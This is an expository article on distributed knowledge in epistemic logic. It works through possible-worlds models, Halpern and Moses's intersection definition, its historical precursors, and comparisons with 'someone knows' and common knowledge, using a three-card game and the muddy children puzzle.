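# Distributed knowledge: what a group knows when its members' information is combined

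## Possible worlds and one agent's knowledge

Distributed knowledge is a concept from epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge and information. A group has distributed knowledge of whatever follows from its members' combined information, even if no single member knows it. Epistemic logicians call the members "agents" and use the word for anything to which they ascribe information, including people, robots, the processors in a computer network and even wires.

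In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) introduce distributed knowledge with an example. Alice knows that Bob loves Carol or Susan, but not which of them. Charlie knows only that it isn't Carol. Neither of them knows that Bob loves Susan, but it follows from what they know together, so they have distributed knowledge of it.

Alice and Charlie may never have spoken, and perhaps nobody has drawn the conclusion about Susan. Anyone who still says that the pair has this information assumes that a group has whatever information any of its members has (inclusion) and that it also has the consequences of what it has (closure). One might want to add the principle of full communication, that a group has only the information that follows from sentences its individual members know. This principle needs a separate argument. All three claims presuppose some account of what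 it is for a single agent to have information.

### Worlds and information states

The usual account starts from the idea that information rules out possibilities. *Logic 2*, a set of course notes on modal logic, gives the example of a crime with three suspects: the gardener, the butler and the cook. A credible witness reports that the gardener was out of town, which reduces the open possibilities from three to two.

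A possible world is a way things might be, complete in every respect the model describes. For the crime, a world need only fix who did it. For a poker game, it would fix how the cards are distributed. An agent's information state at a world is the set of worlds the agent considers possible there, and the agent knows something if it is true in every world of that set. Fagin and colleagues imagine a man walking through San Francisco on a sunny day with no news of the weather in London. It is sunny in San Francisco in all the worlds he considers possible, so he knows that it is sunny there. He doesn't know whether it is sunny in London, because in some of those worlds it is raining there. An agent knows more as this set of worlds shrinks. If a reliable source tells the man that London is sunny too, for example, he no longer considers the worlds with rain in London possible.

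The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed this approach in a 1962 book. Rendsvig, Symons and Wang (2023), in *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, quote his much later remark that knowledge, from a purely logical point of view, involves "a dichotomy of the space of all possible scenarios". Some scenarios are compatible with what a person knows and the rest are not. Hintikka thought that most of epistemic logic needs only this distinction.

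Suppose, for simplicity, that Bob loves at most one person. Then we can model the gossip with three worlds: c, where he loves Carol; s, where he loves Susan; and o, where he loves somebody else or nobody. The actual world is s. Alice's information state there is {c, s}. She knows that Bob loves Carol or Susan, because this is true in both worlds, but she does not know that he loves Susan, because this is false in c. Charlie's information state is {s, o}. He knows that Bob does not love Carol, because this is true in both of his worlds, but he does not know that Bob loves Susan, because this is false in o.

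More formally, a model consists of a set of worlds, a specification of which basic facts hold in each of them, and an accessibility relation R_i for every agent i. The relation links a world w to every world that i considers possible at w. Sentences about basic facts combine with "not", "and" and "if … then" in the ordinary way, and for knowledge there is one further clause:

K_i φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that w R_i v.

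K_i φ means "agent i knows φ". Since K_i φ is itself true at some worlds and false at others, the same clause also covers knowledge about knowledge. Fagin and colleagues show this with three worlds and two agents. It is sunny in w1 and w3 but not in w2. Agent 1 cannot tell w1 from w2, and agent 2 cannot tell w1 from w3. At w1, agent 2 therefore knows that it is sunny and agent 1 does not. Agent 1 does know that agent 2 knows whether it is sunny, because agent 2 knows this in both w1 and w2. Agent 2 does not know that agent 1 is ignorant, because in w3 agent 1 would know that it is sunny. Although w1 and w3 have the same weather, they have to be separate worlds because agent 1 knows that it is sunny in w3 but not in w1.

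### Information from what an agent sees or holds

So far R_i could be any relation, but in many applications the obvious choice is to link two worlds if the agent has the same information in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a yard but cannot see it. The yard may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, which gives four worlds. A hen in the yard clucks all the time, and a dog never barks. Zoe therefore cannot tell "hen and dog" from "hen only", or "dog only" from "empty yard", but she can always tell from the clucking whether there is a hen.

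Two worlds agree when Zoe hears the same thing in both. This relation is reflexive (every world agrees with itself), symmetric (if w agrees with v, then v agrees with w) and transitive (if w agrees with v and v agrees with u, then w agrees with u). A relation with these three properties is called an equivalence relation, and it partitions the worlds into cells that do not overlap and together cover them all. The agent's information state at a world is the cell that contains that world. Economists, following a 1976 paper by Robert Aumann, tend to begin with the partition, while logicians begin with the relation. Fagin and colleagues prove that one can translate between the two without changing what anybody knows.

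Computers fit the same pattern. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) requires that an agent's knowledge at a given time depend only on its local history, which consists of its initial information and the events it has observed since. A processor with the same history in two situations therefore has the same knowledge in both, and having the same history is again an equivalence relation.

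When something other than information affects which worlds an agent considers possible, the relation may not be reflexive or symmetric. Fagin and colleagues describe a father, Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son is taking drugs. If the son is taking them, the actual world is not among the worlds Fred considers possible, so the relation is not reflexive. Fred has also forgotten that his wife said she was visiting a friend, and he thinks she may have said she was visiting her brother. But she had recently quarrelled with her brother, so Fred would have remembered her saying that. Symmetry therefore fails, because Fred considers the world where she mentioned her brother possible from the actual world, but would not consider the actual world possible from that one. Fagin and colleagues remark that a little reflection might have led Fred to rule out the world where she mentioned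 her brother, but people do not always reflect.

If every R_i is an equivalence relation, the logic of K_i is the system known as S5. These are its principles for knowledge, to which one adds ordinary propositional logic:

| Principle | Form | Plain reading | What it requires of R_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | (K_i φ ∧ K_i(φ → ψ)) → K_i ψ | An agent who knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, knows ψ | Nothing |
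| Generalisation | If φ is true at every world of the model, so is K_i φ | Agents know whatever could not have been otherwise in the model | Nothing |
| Factivity | K_i φ → φ | Only truths are known | Reflexivity |
| Positive introspection | K_i φ → K_i K_i φ | Agents know what they know | Transitivity |
| Negative introspection | ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ | Agents know what they do not know | Symmetry and transitivity |

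Philosophers broadly accept factivity, and many think it separates knowledge from belief. The two introspection principles are much more contentious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka rejected negative introspection, and Timothy Williamson has argued against positive introspection.

*Logic 2* gives an argument against symmetry. Suppose we know that we have hands. Then a world in which we are brains in a vat, with exactly our present experiences, is incompatible with what we know. But a brain in that vat knows so little that our world is compatible with everything it knows. So our world is accessible from the vat world, but not the reverse.

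The case against positive introspection in the same notes rests on the idea that a person knows p only if p is true in all nearby worlds, meaning worlds the person could easily have been in. Nearness is not transitive, since two short steps may lead quite far away. So p can be true in every nearby world but false in a world near one of those, and then a person may know p without knowing that they know it.

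These are good arguments about "know" in its everyday sense, but they do not affect the model of Zoe and the yard. If information consists only of experiences, the vat world and the actual world are in the same cell, symmetry holds, and we do not know we have hands. The dispute is about what should count as having the same information. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) argues that equivalence relations make sense if R_i links the worlds that an agent cannot distinguish on the basis of the information received. Introspection then needs no further assumption, because the agent has the same cell as its information state in every world of that cell, and so knows the same things about the facts in each of them.

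### Why closure does not depend on the relation

Closure does not depend on how such disputes turn out. Suppose K_i φ and K_i(φ → ψ) are true at a world w.

1. Then φ and φ → ψ are both true at every world that i considers possible at w.
2. At any single world where φ and φ → ψ are true, ψ is true as well, by the meaning of "if … then".
3. So ψ is true at every world that i considers possible at w, which is to say that K_i ψ is true at w.

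The proof does not use reflexivity, symmetry or transitivity, so closure holds even for Fred, who misjudges his own family. Fagin and colleagues accordingly describe closure as a principle that the possible-worlds approach itself seems to force on us, whatever properties the relations have. The proof also does not require i to be a single agent. It works for any operator that means "true in all worlds of a certain set", including an operator for a group once we specify the group's set, which is usually the worlds that all members consider possible.

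On the reading that matters here, K_i describes the information an agent has, not the agent's reasoning. If what a person knows entails p, their information settles p, whether or not they realise it. *Logic 2* calls this implicit knowledge. In this sense, agents know all the consequences of what they know. That may seem absurd, since someone who has learned the axioms of a mathematical theory does not thereby know every theorem in the ordinary sense, and many philosophers hold this "logical omniscience" against the whole approach.

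Fagin and colleagues use an "external" notion of knowledge, which someone such as a system's designer ascribes to the system's components. They do not assume that an agent computes its knowledge or can use it to answer questions, so they can say that a wire knows something. They make the same point about a puzzle in which children have to work out from one another's answers whether they have mud on their own foreheads. A child who is not particularly bright may have all the information needed and still fail to see what follows from it. Such a child knows the answer only in the external sense, which is not enough to answer the question. Fagin and colleagues do not think there is one right model of knowledge, and they recommend this one for the purposes it suits.

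This makes the gossip example somewhat less strange. If one agent can have information that nobody has extracted, then we can't deny that the pair has the information about Susan just because nobody has yet drawn the conclusion.

### A game with three cards

Fagin and colleagues also describe a game with three cards, A, B and C. Players 1 and 2 each take one card, look at it and keep it hidden, and the third card stays face down on the table. A world is a pair that gives player 1's card and then player 2's, so in (A, B) player 1 has A, player 2 has B, and C is on the table. There are six worlds: (A, B), (A, C), (B, A), (B, C), (C, A) and (C, B).

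Apart from the rules, each player knows only their own card. Two worlds are therefore in the same cell for player 1 if their first entries match, and for player 2 if their second entries match.

| Card in hand | Player 1's cell | Player 2's cell |
|---|---|---|
| A | (A, B), (A, C) | (B, A), (C, A) |
| B | (B, A), (B, C) | (A, B), (C, B) |
| C | (C, A), (C, B) | (A, C), (B, C) |

If (A, B) is the actual world, player 1 knows that she holds A, because that is true in both worlds of her cell. She also knows that if she holds A, player 2 does not, because there is only one A in the game. By closure, she knows that player 2 does not hold A and must have B or C, which is also true in both worlds of her cell. She also knows that player 2 does not know she holds A, because he considers (C, B) possible in (A, B) and (B, C) possible in (A, C).

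The model must include (B, C) even when the actual world is (A, B) and both players can rule out (B, C) from their own cards. Player 1 considers (A, C) possible, and in (A, C) player 2 would consider (B, C) possible. Without (B, C), the model would be wrong about what player 1 knows about player 2.

Neither player knows the full deal in (A, B), because player 1 cannot tell it from (A, C) and player 2 cannot tell it from (C, B).

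## Defining pooled knowledge, 1945 to 1990

In the three-card game, the two players' hands together determine the whole deal, although neither player knows the whole deal. Economists and philosophers discussed information divided among several people in this way long before logicians had an operator for it.

### Hayek, Williams and Hilpinen

The economist Friedrich Hayek used the idea to argue against central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) points out that an economy runs largely on knowledge of particular times and places. For example, a shipper may know of a steamer that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent may know of a short-lived opportunity. Such knowledge exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge", and no planner ever has all of it. If one mind had all the relevant information, it could find the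 best use of resources by logic alone. Prices allow people to manage without such a mind. When tin becomes scarce, its users economise on it, and most of them never learn why it is scarce. According to Hayek, a single mind with everybody's information might have reached the same outcome.

Like Hayek, the logicians who later defined distributed knowledge imagined a single mind with everybody's information, but they asked only what it would know, not whether it could exist. They usually assumed that only truths can be known, a property called factivity. Truths cannot contradict one another, so when two pieces of what Hayek calls knowledge conflict, at least one would not count as knowledge for them.

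Philosophers came to the subject through Bernard Williams's remark that "if p is known, then somebody must surely know it". Hilpinen (1977), in *Remarks on Personal and Impersonal Knowledge*, quotes it and adds that Williams thought this apparent platitude had strongly counterintuitive consequences.

Williams's remark that somebody must know whatever is known can lead to a contradiction, as the gossip about Bob shows. Suppose that whatever Alice or Charlie knows is known, and that whatever follows from what is known is also known. Then it is known that Bob loves Susan, so by Williams's remark somebody must know it. But if only Alice and Charlie have any information about the matter, nobody knows it. At least one of the three assumptions must be false. Hilpinen works with a notion of "impersonal knowledge" that does not require a knower.

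Impersonal knowledge in this sense satisfies inclusion, though this was not obvious. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had suggested that people's reports of their present thoughts and sensations do not belong to public knowledge. If so, someone could know something that is not publicly known. Hilpinen accepts that such a restricted notion exists. However, private knowledge cannot be incompatible with public knowledge, so in principle one can extend the public stock until it includes everyone's private knowledge.

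He includes in the closure only what follows by deduction. Suppose ten doctors have each seen one patient fall ill after taking a new drug. One case proves little, but ten might justify the conclusion that the drug is dangerous. On this account the conclusion is not even impersonally known until somebody draws it, because the ten cases support it without entailing it. The possible-worlds approach gives the same result, since the doctors' reports are consistent with a world in which all ten illnesses were a coincidence.

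Hintikka had argued that people who know something need only know those of its consequences that are simple enough to be part of understanding it. Hilpinen also suggests that one could perhaps weaken the principles for impersonal knowledge in a similar way.

In the notes to the first chapter of their 1995 textbook, Fagin and colleagues credit Halpern and Moses with introducing distributed knowledge and mention none of this earlier work. They give the date as 1990 because they cite the latest version of every paper. In *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge*, Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois (2026) trace the notion to Hayek, Hilpinen and Don Swanson's work on "undiscovered public knowledge", and they name the 1984 conference paper by Halpern and Moses as the earliest source in epistemic logic. The two accounts are compatible because the earlier writers had the idea under other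 names and for other purposes, and Halpern and Moses made it part of a formal logic.

### What someone who knew it all would know

Halpern and Moses were interested in networks of computers. Each processor can act only on its own information, but designers often need to consider the processors' combined information. Halpern and Moses write that knowledge of φ is distributed in a group G if "someone who knew everything that each member of G knows would know φ". Fagin and colleagues call this imaginary person a "wise man".

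One of Halpern and Moses's examples is deadlock, in which a system stops because its processes are waiting for one another. Suppose that processor 1 is waiting for processor 2, processor 2 for processor 3, and processor 3 for processor 1, and that each knows only which processor it is waiting for. None of them knows that there is a deadlock, because as far as each can tell, the others are just busy. But the three facts together entail that none of them will ever continue. The system therefore has distributed knowledge of the deadlock before any detection algorithm runs. When one does run, the processors exchange messages until at least one of them knows of the deadlock. Halpern and Moses call this kind of change "fact discovery".

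In fact discovery, messages only bring together information that the group already has, but communication can also give a group new information. *What Can Machines Know?*, a 1986 paper by Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, describes a case in which Alice sends Bob the message "Hello" over a line that may or may not be working. Before she sends it, nothing that either of them knows settles whether the line works. When the message arrives, Bob knows that the line works, because otherwise he would have received nothing, so the pair has gained distributed knowledge. This cannot happen if the agents observe their environment before they talk about it and the facts they discuss do not affect which messages get through.

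### The definition by intersection

In the 1990 version, Halpern and Moses make precise the informal definition's idea of knowing everything that each member knows. Their worlds are "points", each consisting of a possible run of the system and a time. At every point each processor has a view, which depends only on its history, and it cannot distinguish two points if its view is the same in both.

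They then suggest imagining that a group can distinguish two points if at least one of its members can. On this assumption, the group fails to distinguish two points only if every member fails to. Its information state is therefore the set of worlds that all members consider possible, which is the intersection of their information states. In the notation for accessibility relations, the definition is:

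A group G has distributed knowledge of φ at a world w, written D_G φ, if and only if φ is true at every world v that all members of G consider possible at w, meaning that w R_i v for every member i of G.

In the gossip example, Alice's information state is {c, s} and Charlie's is {s, o}. Only s is in both, and Bob loves Susan in s, so Alice and Charlie have distributed knowledge that he loves her.

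Members' information is combined by taking the intersection of the sets of worlds they consider possible. The intersection is used because information rules out possibilities, so more information means a smaller set. A world stays in the group's set only if no member can rule it out. With the union instead, φ would have to be true in every world that any member considers possible, which is the condition for every member to know φ.

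Halpern and Moses also give an exact version of the wise man by describing the group as a single agent. They define the group's joint view at a point as the set of pairs consisting of a member and that member's view. Two points have the same joint view exactly if every member has the same view at both, so the group has distributed knowledge of precisely what a single agent with the joint view would know.

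The joint view has to record which member has which view. In the card game, someone who knew that one player had seen A and the other B could not tell (A, B) from (B, A) without also knowing which player had seen which.

In a group with only one member, distributed knowledge is the same as individual knowledge, because there is no one else's information to add. The definition is still standard. *Comparing Knowledge* (2025) calls the intersection of the members' relations "joint possibility" and treats individual knowledge as the distributed knowledge of a one-member group.

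A group's distributed knowledge depends on what counts as a member's view. Halpern and Moses discuss several choices. A processor whose view is its complete history never loses information about what it has observed, but one whose view is only its current internal state can forget. For example, one processor might receive a message, tell nobody and later erase it. The group still has the information that the message arrived if views are complete histories, but may have lost it if they are current states. In that case, there may be a possible world in which the message never arrived and every processor is in the same state as it is now.

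In an extreme case, every processor has the same view at every point of the system. Each processor then knows exactly those facts that are true at all points, so combining their information adds nothing.

### From "implicit" to "distributed"

In 1984, Halpern and Moses called distributed knowledge "implicit knowledge". Fagin, Halpern and Vardi still used this name in 1986 for what the components of a system could deduce by combining all their information. But Hector Levesque, and Fagin and Halpern in another paper, used the same phrase for something a single agent can have. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (2023) explains that in Fagin and Halpern's models, the accessibility relation determines an agent's implicit knowledge, and the agent explicitly knows whatever it implicitly knows and is also aware of.

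These are different. In the single-agent sense, Alice does not implicitly know that Bob loves Susan, because this follows only from her information combined with Charlie's.

Halpern and Moses changed the name in the journal version to avoid the conflict. Fagin and colleagues report that Jan Pachl suggested the new name, "distributed knowledge". The 1990 text still reflects the old name where it describes fact discovery as a change from distributed knowledge to levels of "explicit" knowledge.

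### The argument for closure

Suppose that agent 1 knows φ and agent 2 knows that φ implies ψ. Halpern and Moses use this case to illustrate their informal definition. If G is the group of these two agents, one can argue as follows that G has distributed knowledge of ψ:

1. K_1 φ. This is an assumption.
2. K_2(φ → ψ). This is also an assumption.
3. D_G φ. This follows from step 1 by inclusion.
4. D_G(φ → ψ). This follows from step 2 by inclusion.
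5. D_G ψ. This follows from steps 3 and 4 by closure.

In the gossip example, agent 1 is Charlie, agent 2 is Alice, and φ is "Bob does not love Carol". Alice knows that if Bob does not love Carol, he loves Susan.

The argument does not involve worlds or depend on any definition of D_G. Anyone who accepts both assumptions but denies that the group has ψ must reject either inclusion or closure. Defending the argument with the intersection definition requires showing that inclusion and closure both follow from that definition.

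If any member of a group G knows φ, then G has distributed knowledge of φ. *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014) gives a short proof. Suppose that G does not have distributed knowledge of φ at a world w. Then φ is false in some world v that every member considers possible at w, so no member knows φ at w.

The earlier proof of closure for a single agent works for any fixed set of worlds, so it also works for the worlds that all members consider possible.

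The group's knowledge of ψ also follows directly from what the two agents know. At any world v that both consider possible, φ is true because agent 1 knows it, and φ → ψ is true because agent 2 knows it, so ψ is true as well. Neither agent's knowledge alone guarantees this, since agent 1 may consider possible some worlds where φ is true and ψ is false, and agent 2 may consider possible some where both are false.

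None of these proofs uses reflexivity, symmetry or transitivity. If every member's accessibility relation is an equivalence relation, then so is the relation of having the same joint view. Halpern and Moses conclude that distributed knowledge has all the properties of S5, including factivity and both introspection principles. Factivity also means that every member considers the actual world possible, so the group's set of worlds is never empty.

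This won't convince someone who thinks that groups do not know the consequences of what their members know, because closure follows from the definition and they can simply reject the definition. The case for the definition rests on the assumption that a group can distinguish whatever any of its members can. This is hard to accept if "can distinguish" means that the group is ready to act on the difference, because the member who sees the difference may never tell the others. It is much more plausible if it means that the members' views together are enough to tell the possibilities apart. Halpern and Moses have the second meaning in mind, because they too ascribe knowledge externally, whether or not a processor has computed it.

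### Why "someone knows" is too weak

A simpler way to ascribe knowledge to a group is to count it as knowing whatever at least one of its members knows. Halpern and Moses write S_G φ for "someone in G knows φ". For two agents, S_G φ is K_1 φ ∨ K_2 φ, where ∨ means "or".

In ordinary language, saying that a group knows something can mean that one member knows it or that the members know it by combining their information. *Somebody Knows* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2021) compares "the police know who the killer is" with "the burglars know how to open the safe". The first sentence suggests that at least one officer knows who did it. The second could be true if one burglar knows where the safe is and another knows the combination.

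S_G satisfies inclusion by definition, but it fails closure. Ågotnes and Wáng prove this with a three-world model that has the same structure as the gossip example. Charlie knows that Bob does not love Carol, and Alice knows that if Bob does not love Carol, he loves Susan. Somebody therefore knows each premise, but nobody knows that Bob loves Susan, because Alice considers c possible and Charlie considers o possible.

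Two facts can each be known by somebody in a group without anybody knowing both. In the card game, somebody knows that player 1 holds A, and somebody knows that player 2 holds B, but nobody knows both cards.

The proof of closure fails for S_G because it requires both premises to be true throughout a single set of worlds, but φ may be true throughout one member's information state and φ → ψ throughout another's. Ågotnes and Wáng conclude from this failure that no accessibility relation for the group could make S_G φ equivalent to "φ is true in all accessible worlds".

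Ågotnes and Wáng also determine how much of the conjunction principle still holds for "someone knows". If a group has two members and each of three facts is known to at least one member, then one of them must know at least two of the facts and hence their conjunction. In general, if each of n + 1 facts is known to someone in a group of n members, then someone knows the conjunction of two of them. They prove that this principle and a few elementary ones completely characterise the logic of "someone knows" for a single group, with no special assumptions about the accessibility relations.

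The same thing happens with databases. Suppose one database contains the sentence φ and another contains φ → ψ. If we copy both into one file, the file still does not contain ψ, although the two sentences together imply it. The members' pooled information therefore includes everything that any member knows, along with whatever those things together imply.

*Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names* (2021) uses subgroups to explain why pooling avoids the problem with conjunctions. If one subgroup has distributed knowledge of p and another has distributed knowledge of q, merging them gives a subgroup that has both pieces of information and so has distributed knowledge of "p and q". The same step doesn't work for S_G, because two members cannot be merged into a third member.

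One can, however, add an agent to the model who has the group's combined information. *Epistemic Logics of Structured Intensional Groups* (2023) considers adding an agent for every non-empty set of members, with an accessibility relation that is the intersection of theirs. The original group then has distributed knowledge of something exactly when someone in the enlarged group knows it. In the gossip example, we would add one agent with the information state {s}, who would know that Bob loves Susan.

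### The card game completed

In the world (A, B), player 1 considers two worlds possible, and so does player 2. The table shows how their information combines.

| World | Player 1, who holds A | Player 2, who holds B | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| (A, C) | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| (B, A) | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| (B, C) | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
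| (C, A) | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| (C, B) | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |

Only (A, B) is left, so the players have distributed knowledge of the whole deal. The same holds in the other five worlds, because a world in this model is just a pair of hands, and the players' combined information includes both.

The card on the table illustrates the argument from K_1 φ and K_2(φ → ψ). Let φ be "player 1 holds A" and let ψ be "C is on the table". Player 1 knows φ because she has seen her card. Player 2 holds B, so he knows that if player 1 holds A, the remaining card is C. Neither knows ψ, because player 1 considers (A, C) possible, where B is on the table, and player 2 considers (C, B) possible, where A is on the table. But ψ is true in (A, B), the only world both consider possible, so ψ is distributed knowledge.

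Groups do not always have distributed knowledge of everything. Suppose we add a fourth card, D, and put the two remaining cards face down side by side. If player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B, they can work out from their combined information that C and D are on the table, but not which is on the left. Two worlds remain, and the players could not rule out either by discussing it.

### Inclusion, closure and full communication

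Inclusion and closure are independent of each other and of whether a group has only the information that follows from sentences its members know. We can see this by comparing four conditions under which one might say that a group G has the information that φ.

| Condition | Inclusion | Closure | Full communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some member knows φ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every member knows φ | No | Yes | Yes |
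| φ follows from sentences that individual members know | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| φ is true in every world that all members consider possible | Yes | Yes | Not always |

If every member must know φ for the group to know it, inclusion fails because one member may know something that another does not. Closure holds because if every member knows φ and φ → ψ, every member knows ψ.

In the possible-worlds approach, inclusion and closure follow from the definition. Halpern and Moses also sketch a more general approach, which represents a processor's knowledge or belief by a set of sentences not derived from worlds. One must then assign a set of sentences to each group as well. This set must depend only on the members' joint history, but it need not contain everything in the members' own sets. Halpern and Moses remark that one may want to require this, which would add inclusion as a separate condition.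 One would also have to require closure separately, because an arbitrary set of sentences need not contain everything those sentences imply.

Full communication does not follow from the intersection definition. A member may be able to rule out a world without knowing any sentence that is false there, because the language may have no sentence that distinguishes that world from one the member still considers possible. The group's set of worlds can then be smaller than the set of worlds where everything the members know is true. If "everything that each member knows" means all the sentences that each member knows, the informal and formal definitions may then give different results. They give the same result in the card game, because player 1 knows "player 1 holds A", player 2 knows "player 2 holds B", and these two sentences, together with the rules of the game, entail the rest of the deal.

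## Distributed and common knowledge compared

A group can have distributed knowledge of something that no member knows. For some purposes, though, it is not enough for every member to know something. Even if all drivers know that red means stop, a driver has no reason to feel safe if she thinks that another driver may not know it, as Fagin and colleagues point out. She also has to know that the others know.

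A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the concept in a 1969 study of conventions, where he argued that a convention must be common knowledge among the people who follow it. The computer scientist John McCarthy described common knowledge as what "any fool" knows. Fagin and colleagues contrast this fool with the wise man who has everybody's information.

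### The scale of group knowledge

Halpern and Moses put distributed and common knowledge at opposite ends of a scale. Between them are "someone in G knows φ", written S_G φ, and "everyone in G knows φ", written E_G φ. The subscript G can be dropped when the group is clear, so E² φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and E^k φ repeats "everyone knows that" k times. Common knowledge, C_G φ, requires E^k φ for every k. The table starts with the strongest level.

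| Level | Where φ must be true |
|---|---|
| Common knowledge, C_G φ | In every world at the end of a chain of members' links, however long |
| Repeated "everyone knows", E^k φ | In every world at the end of a chain of k links |
| Everyone knows, E_G φ | In every world that at least one member considers possible |
| Someone knows, S_G φ | In every world that some particular member considers possible |
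| Distributed knowledge, D_G φ | In every world that all members consider possible |

If only truths can be known, each level implies the next one down. For example, if everyone knows that everyone knows φ, then everyone knows φ. If everyone knows φ, then someone does, and if someone knows φ, then by inclusion the group has distributed knowledge of it.

The levels of group knowledge sometimes coincide. Halpern and Moses consider processors that share a single memory and whose knowledge depends only on its contents. These processors all have the same accessibility relation, so the intersection of their relations is that same relation. Because it is transitive, any state reachable by a chain of links is also reachable by a single link. Whatever is distributed knowledge among these processors is therefore also common knowledge.

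In a network where each processor has its own memory, all the levels of group knowledge are different. Halpern and Moses add that the differences matter in practice, because for any two levels there is some task that a group can perform with the higher level but not with the lower.

### Chains and partitions

Both operators depend on the members' accessibility relations. Distributed knowledge at a world w depends only on the worlds to which every member's relation links w. Common knowledge at w depends on every world that can be reached from w by a chain of links, which may come from different members' relations.

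The chains come from knowledge about knowledge. Suppose player 1 considers world u possible, and in u player 2 would consider world v possible. If φ is false in v, then player 2 does not know φ in u, so player 1 does not know that player 2 knows φ. E² φ is therefore false if φ is false at the end of a chain of two links, and Eⁿ φ is false if φ is false at the end of a chain of n links.

In the game with three cards, the players have distributed knowledge of the whole deal. But the following chain leads from (A, B) through all the other worlds:

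(A, B) – (A, C) – (B, C) – (B, A) – (C, A) – (C, B)

Player 1 supplies the first, third and fifth links, and player 2 supplies the other two. The players therefore have common knowledge only of what is true in all six deals, for example that they hold different cards.

When the relations are equivalence relations, we can also describe both operators with Aumann's partitions. Partition P is finer than partition Q, and Q is coarser than P, if each cell of P lies inside a cell of Q. The finer partition represents at least as much information as the coarser one.

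- The join of the members' partitions is their coarsest common refinement. Its cells are the non-empty intersections of the members' cells. A group has distributed knowledge of φ at w if φ is true throughout the cell of the join that contains w.
- The meet is their finest common coarsening. To construct it, we merge cells of different members whenever they overlap, until no member's cell crosses a boundary. φ is common knowledge at w if φ is true throughout the cell of the meet that contains w.

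In the card game, the join has six cells with one world each, and the meet has a single cell with all six worlds. The wise man is in effect an agent whose partition is the join, and the fool is one whose partition is the meet. Fagin and colleagues note that Aumann's definition makes common knowledge easier to check, because one only has to see whether one set of worlds lies inside another, while the original definition has infinitely many conditions.

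### The muddy children

A well-known puzzle shows how much distributed and common knowledge can differ. Three children have been playing, and some have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy, and each time they all answer at once. We assume it is common knowledge that the children see and hear well, tell the truth and reason perfectly, and that their father is truthful.

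Fagin and colleagues represent a world by three digits, one for each child, with 1 for a muddy forehead and 0 for a clean one. This gives eight worlds. Suppose the actual world is (1, 0, 1), so that children 1 and 3 are muddy. Before the father speaks, each child considers two worlds possible, which differ only in that child's own forehead:

- Child 1 considers (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) possible.
- Child 2 considers (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) possible.
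- Child 3 considers (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) possible.

Only (1, 0, 1) is on all three lists, so the children have distributed knowledge of exactly who is muddy. Any two of them have enough information between them, since each can see the forehead that the other cannot.

Let p be "at least one child is muddy". Every child can see some mud, so everyone knows p. But child 1 considers (0, 0, 1) possible, and in that world child 3 would see two clean foreheads and consider (0, 0, 0) possible. Child 1 therefore does not know that child 3 knows p, and E² p is false. So p is not common knowledge, although it is a very weak consequence of the children's distributed knowledge. In general, if k children are muddy, E^(k−1) p is true and E^k p is false, because each link changes only one forehead, so it takes k links to reach the world without mud.

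The father's announcement removes all links from the other worlds to (0, 0, 0). Every world reachable from (1, 0, 1) by a chain of links now has a muddy child, so p is common knowledge. The announcement changes what the children know about one another. For example, child 1 now knows that in (0, 0, 1) child 3 would know that their own forehead is muddy. The announcement does not change which worlds any of the children considers possible in (1, 0, 1), and it adds nothing to their pooled information about who is muddy.

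That is why the answers become informative. If only one child were muddy, that child would answer "yes" to the first question. When they all say "no", the children can also rule out the three worlds with one muddy child. This eliminates (0, 0, 1) for child 1 and (1, 0, 0) for child 3, so both answer "yes" to the second question.

| Stage | Child 1 considers possible | Child 2 considers possible | Child 3 considers possible | Worlds reachable by chains |
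|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | (1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) | 8 |
| After the announcement | (1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) | 7 |
| After the first answers | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 4 |
| After the second answers | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Child 2 learns the truth from the second round of answers, because in (1, 1, 1) nobody would have said "yes" yet. The truth, which was distributed knowledge at the start, is then common knowledge.

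If the father had asked his questions without the announcement, the children would have answered "no" forever. In each of the original eight worlds, no child can rule out the world in which only their own forehead is different. Everyone can therefore predict the answers, so nobody learns anything from them.

A more informative announcement can be less useful. If the father says instead that child 1 is muddy, child 1 answers "yes" whatever the other foreheads look like, and the others answer "no", so child 3 never finds out whether their own forehead is muddy.

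It also matters that the father speaks publicly. If he told each child p in private, they would learn nothing new. Fagin and colleagues also imagine that every child has hidden a microphone on each of the others. Each child then knows that all the others have heard the father, but p is still not common knowledge, because the children do not know about one another's microphones.

### What happens when the group grows

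When a new member joins a group, its distributed knowledge may grow but cannot shrink, because the new member may rule out more worlds but cannot bring back any that others have ruled out. Its common knowledge may shrink but cannot grow, because the new member's links may extend the chains to further worlds. In a group with only one member, distributed knowledge is that member's knowledge, and so is common knowledge if the member's relation is an equivalence relation.

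We can see this with the muddy children in (1, 0, 1), before their father speaks.

| Group | Worlds that matter for distributed knowledge | Worlds that matter for common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Children 1 and 3 | 1 | 4 |
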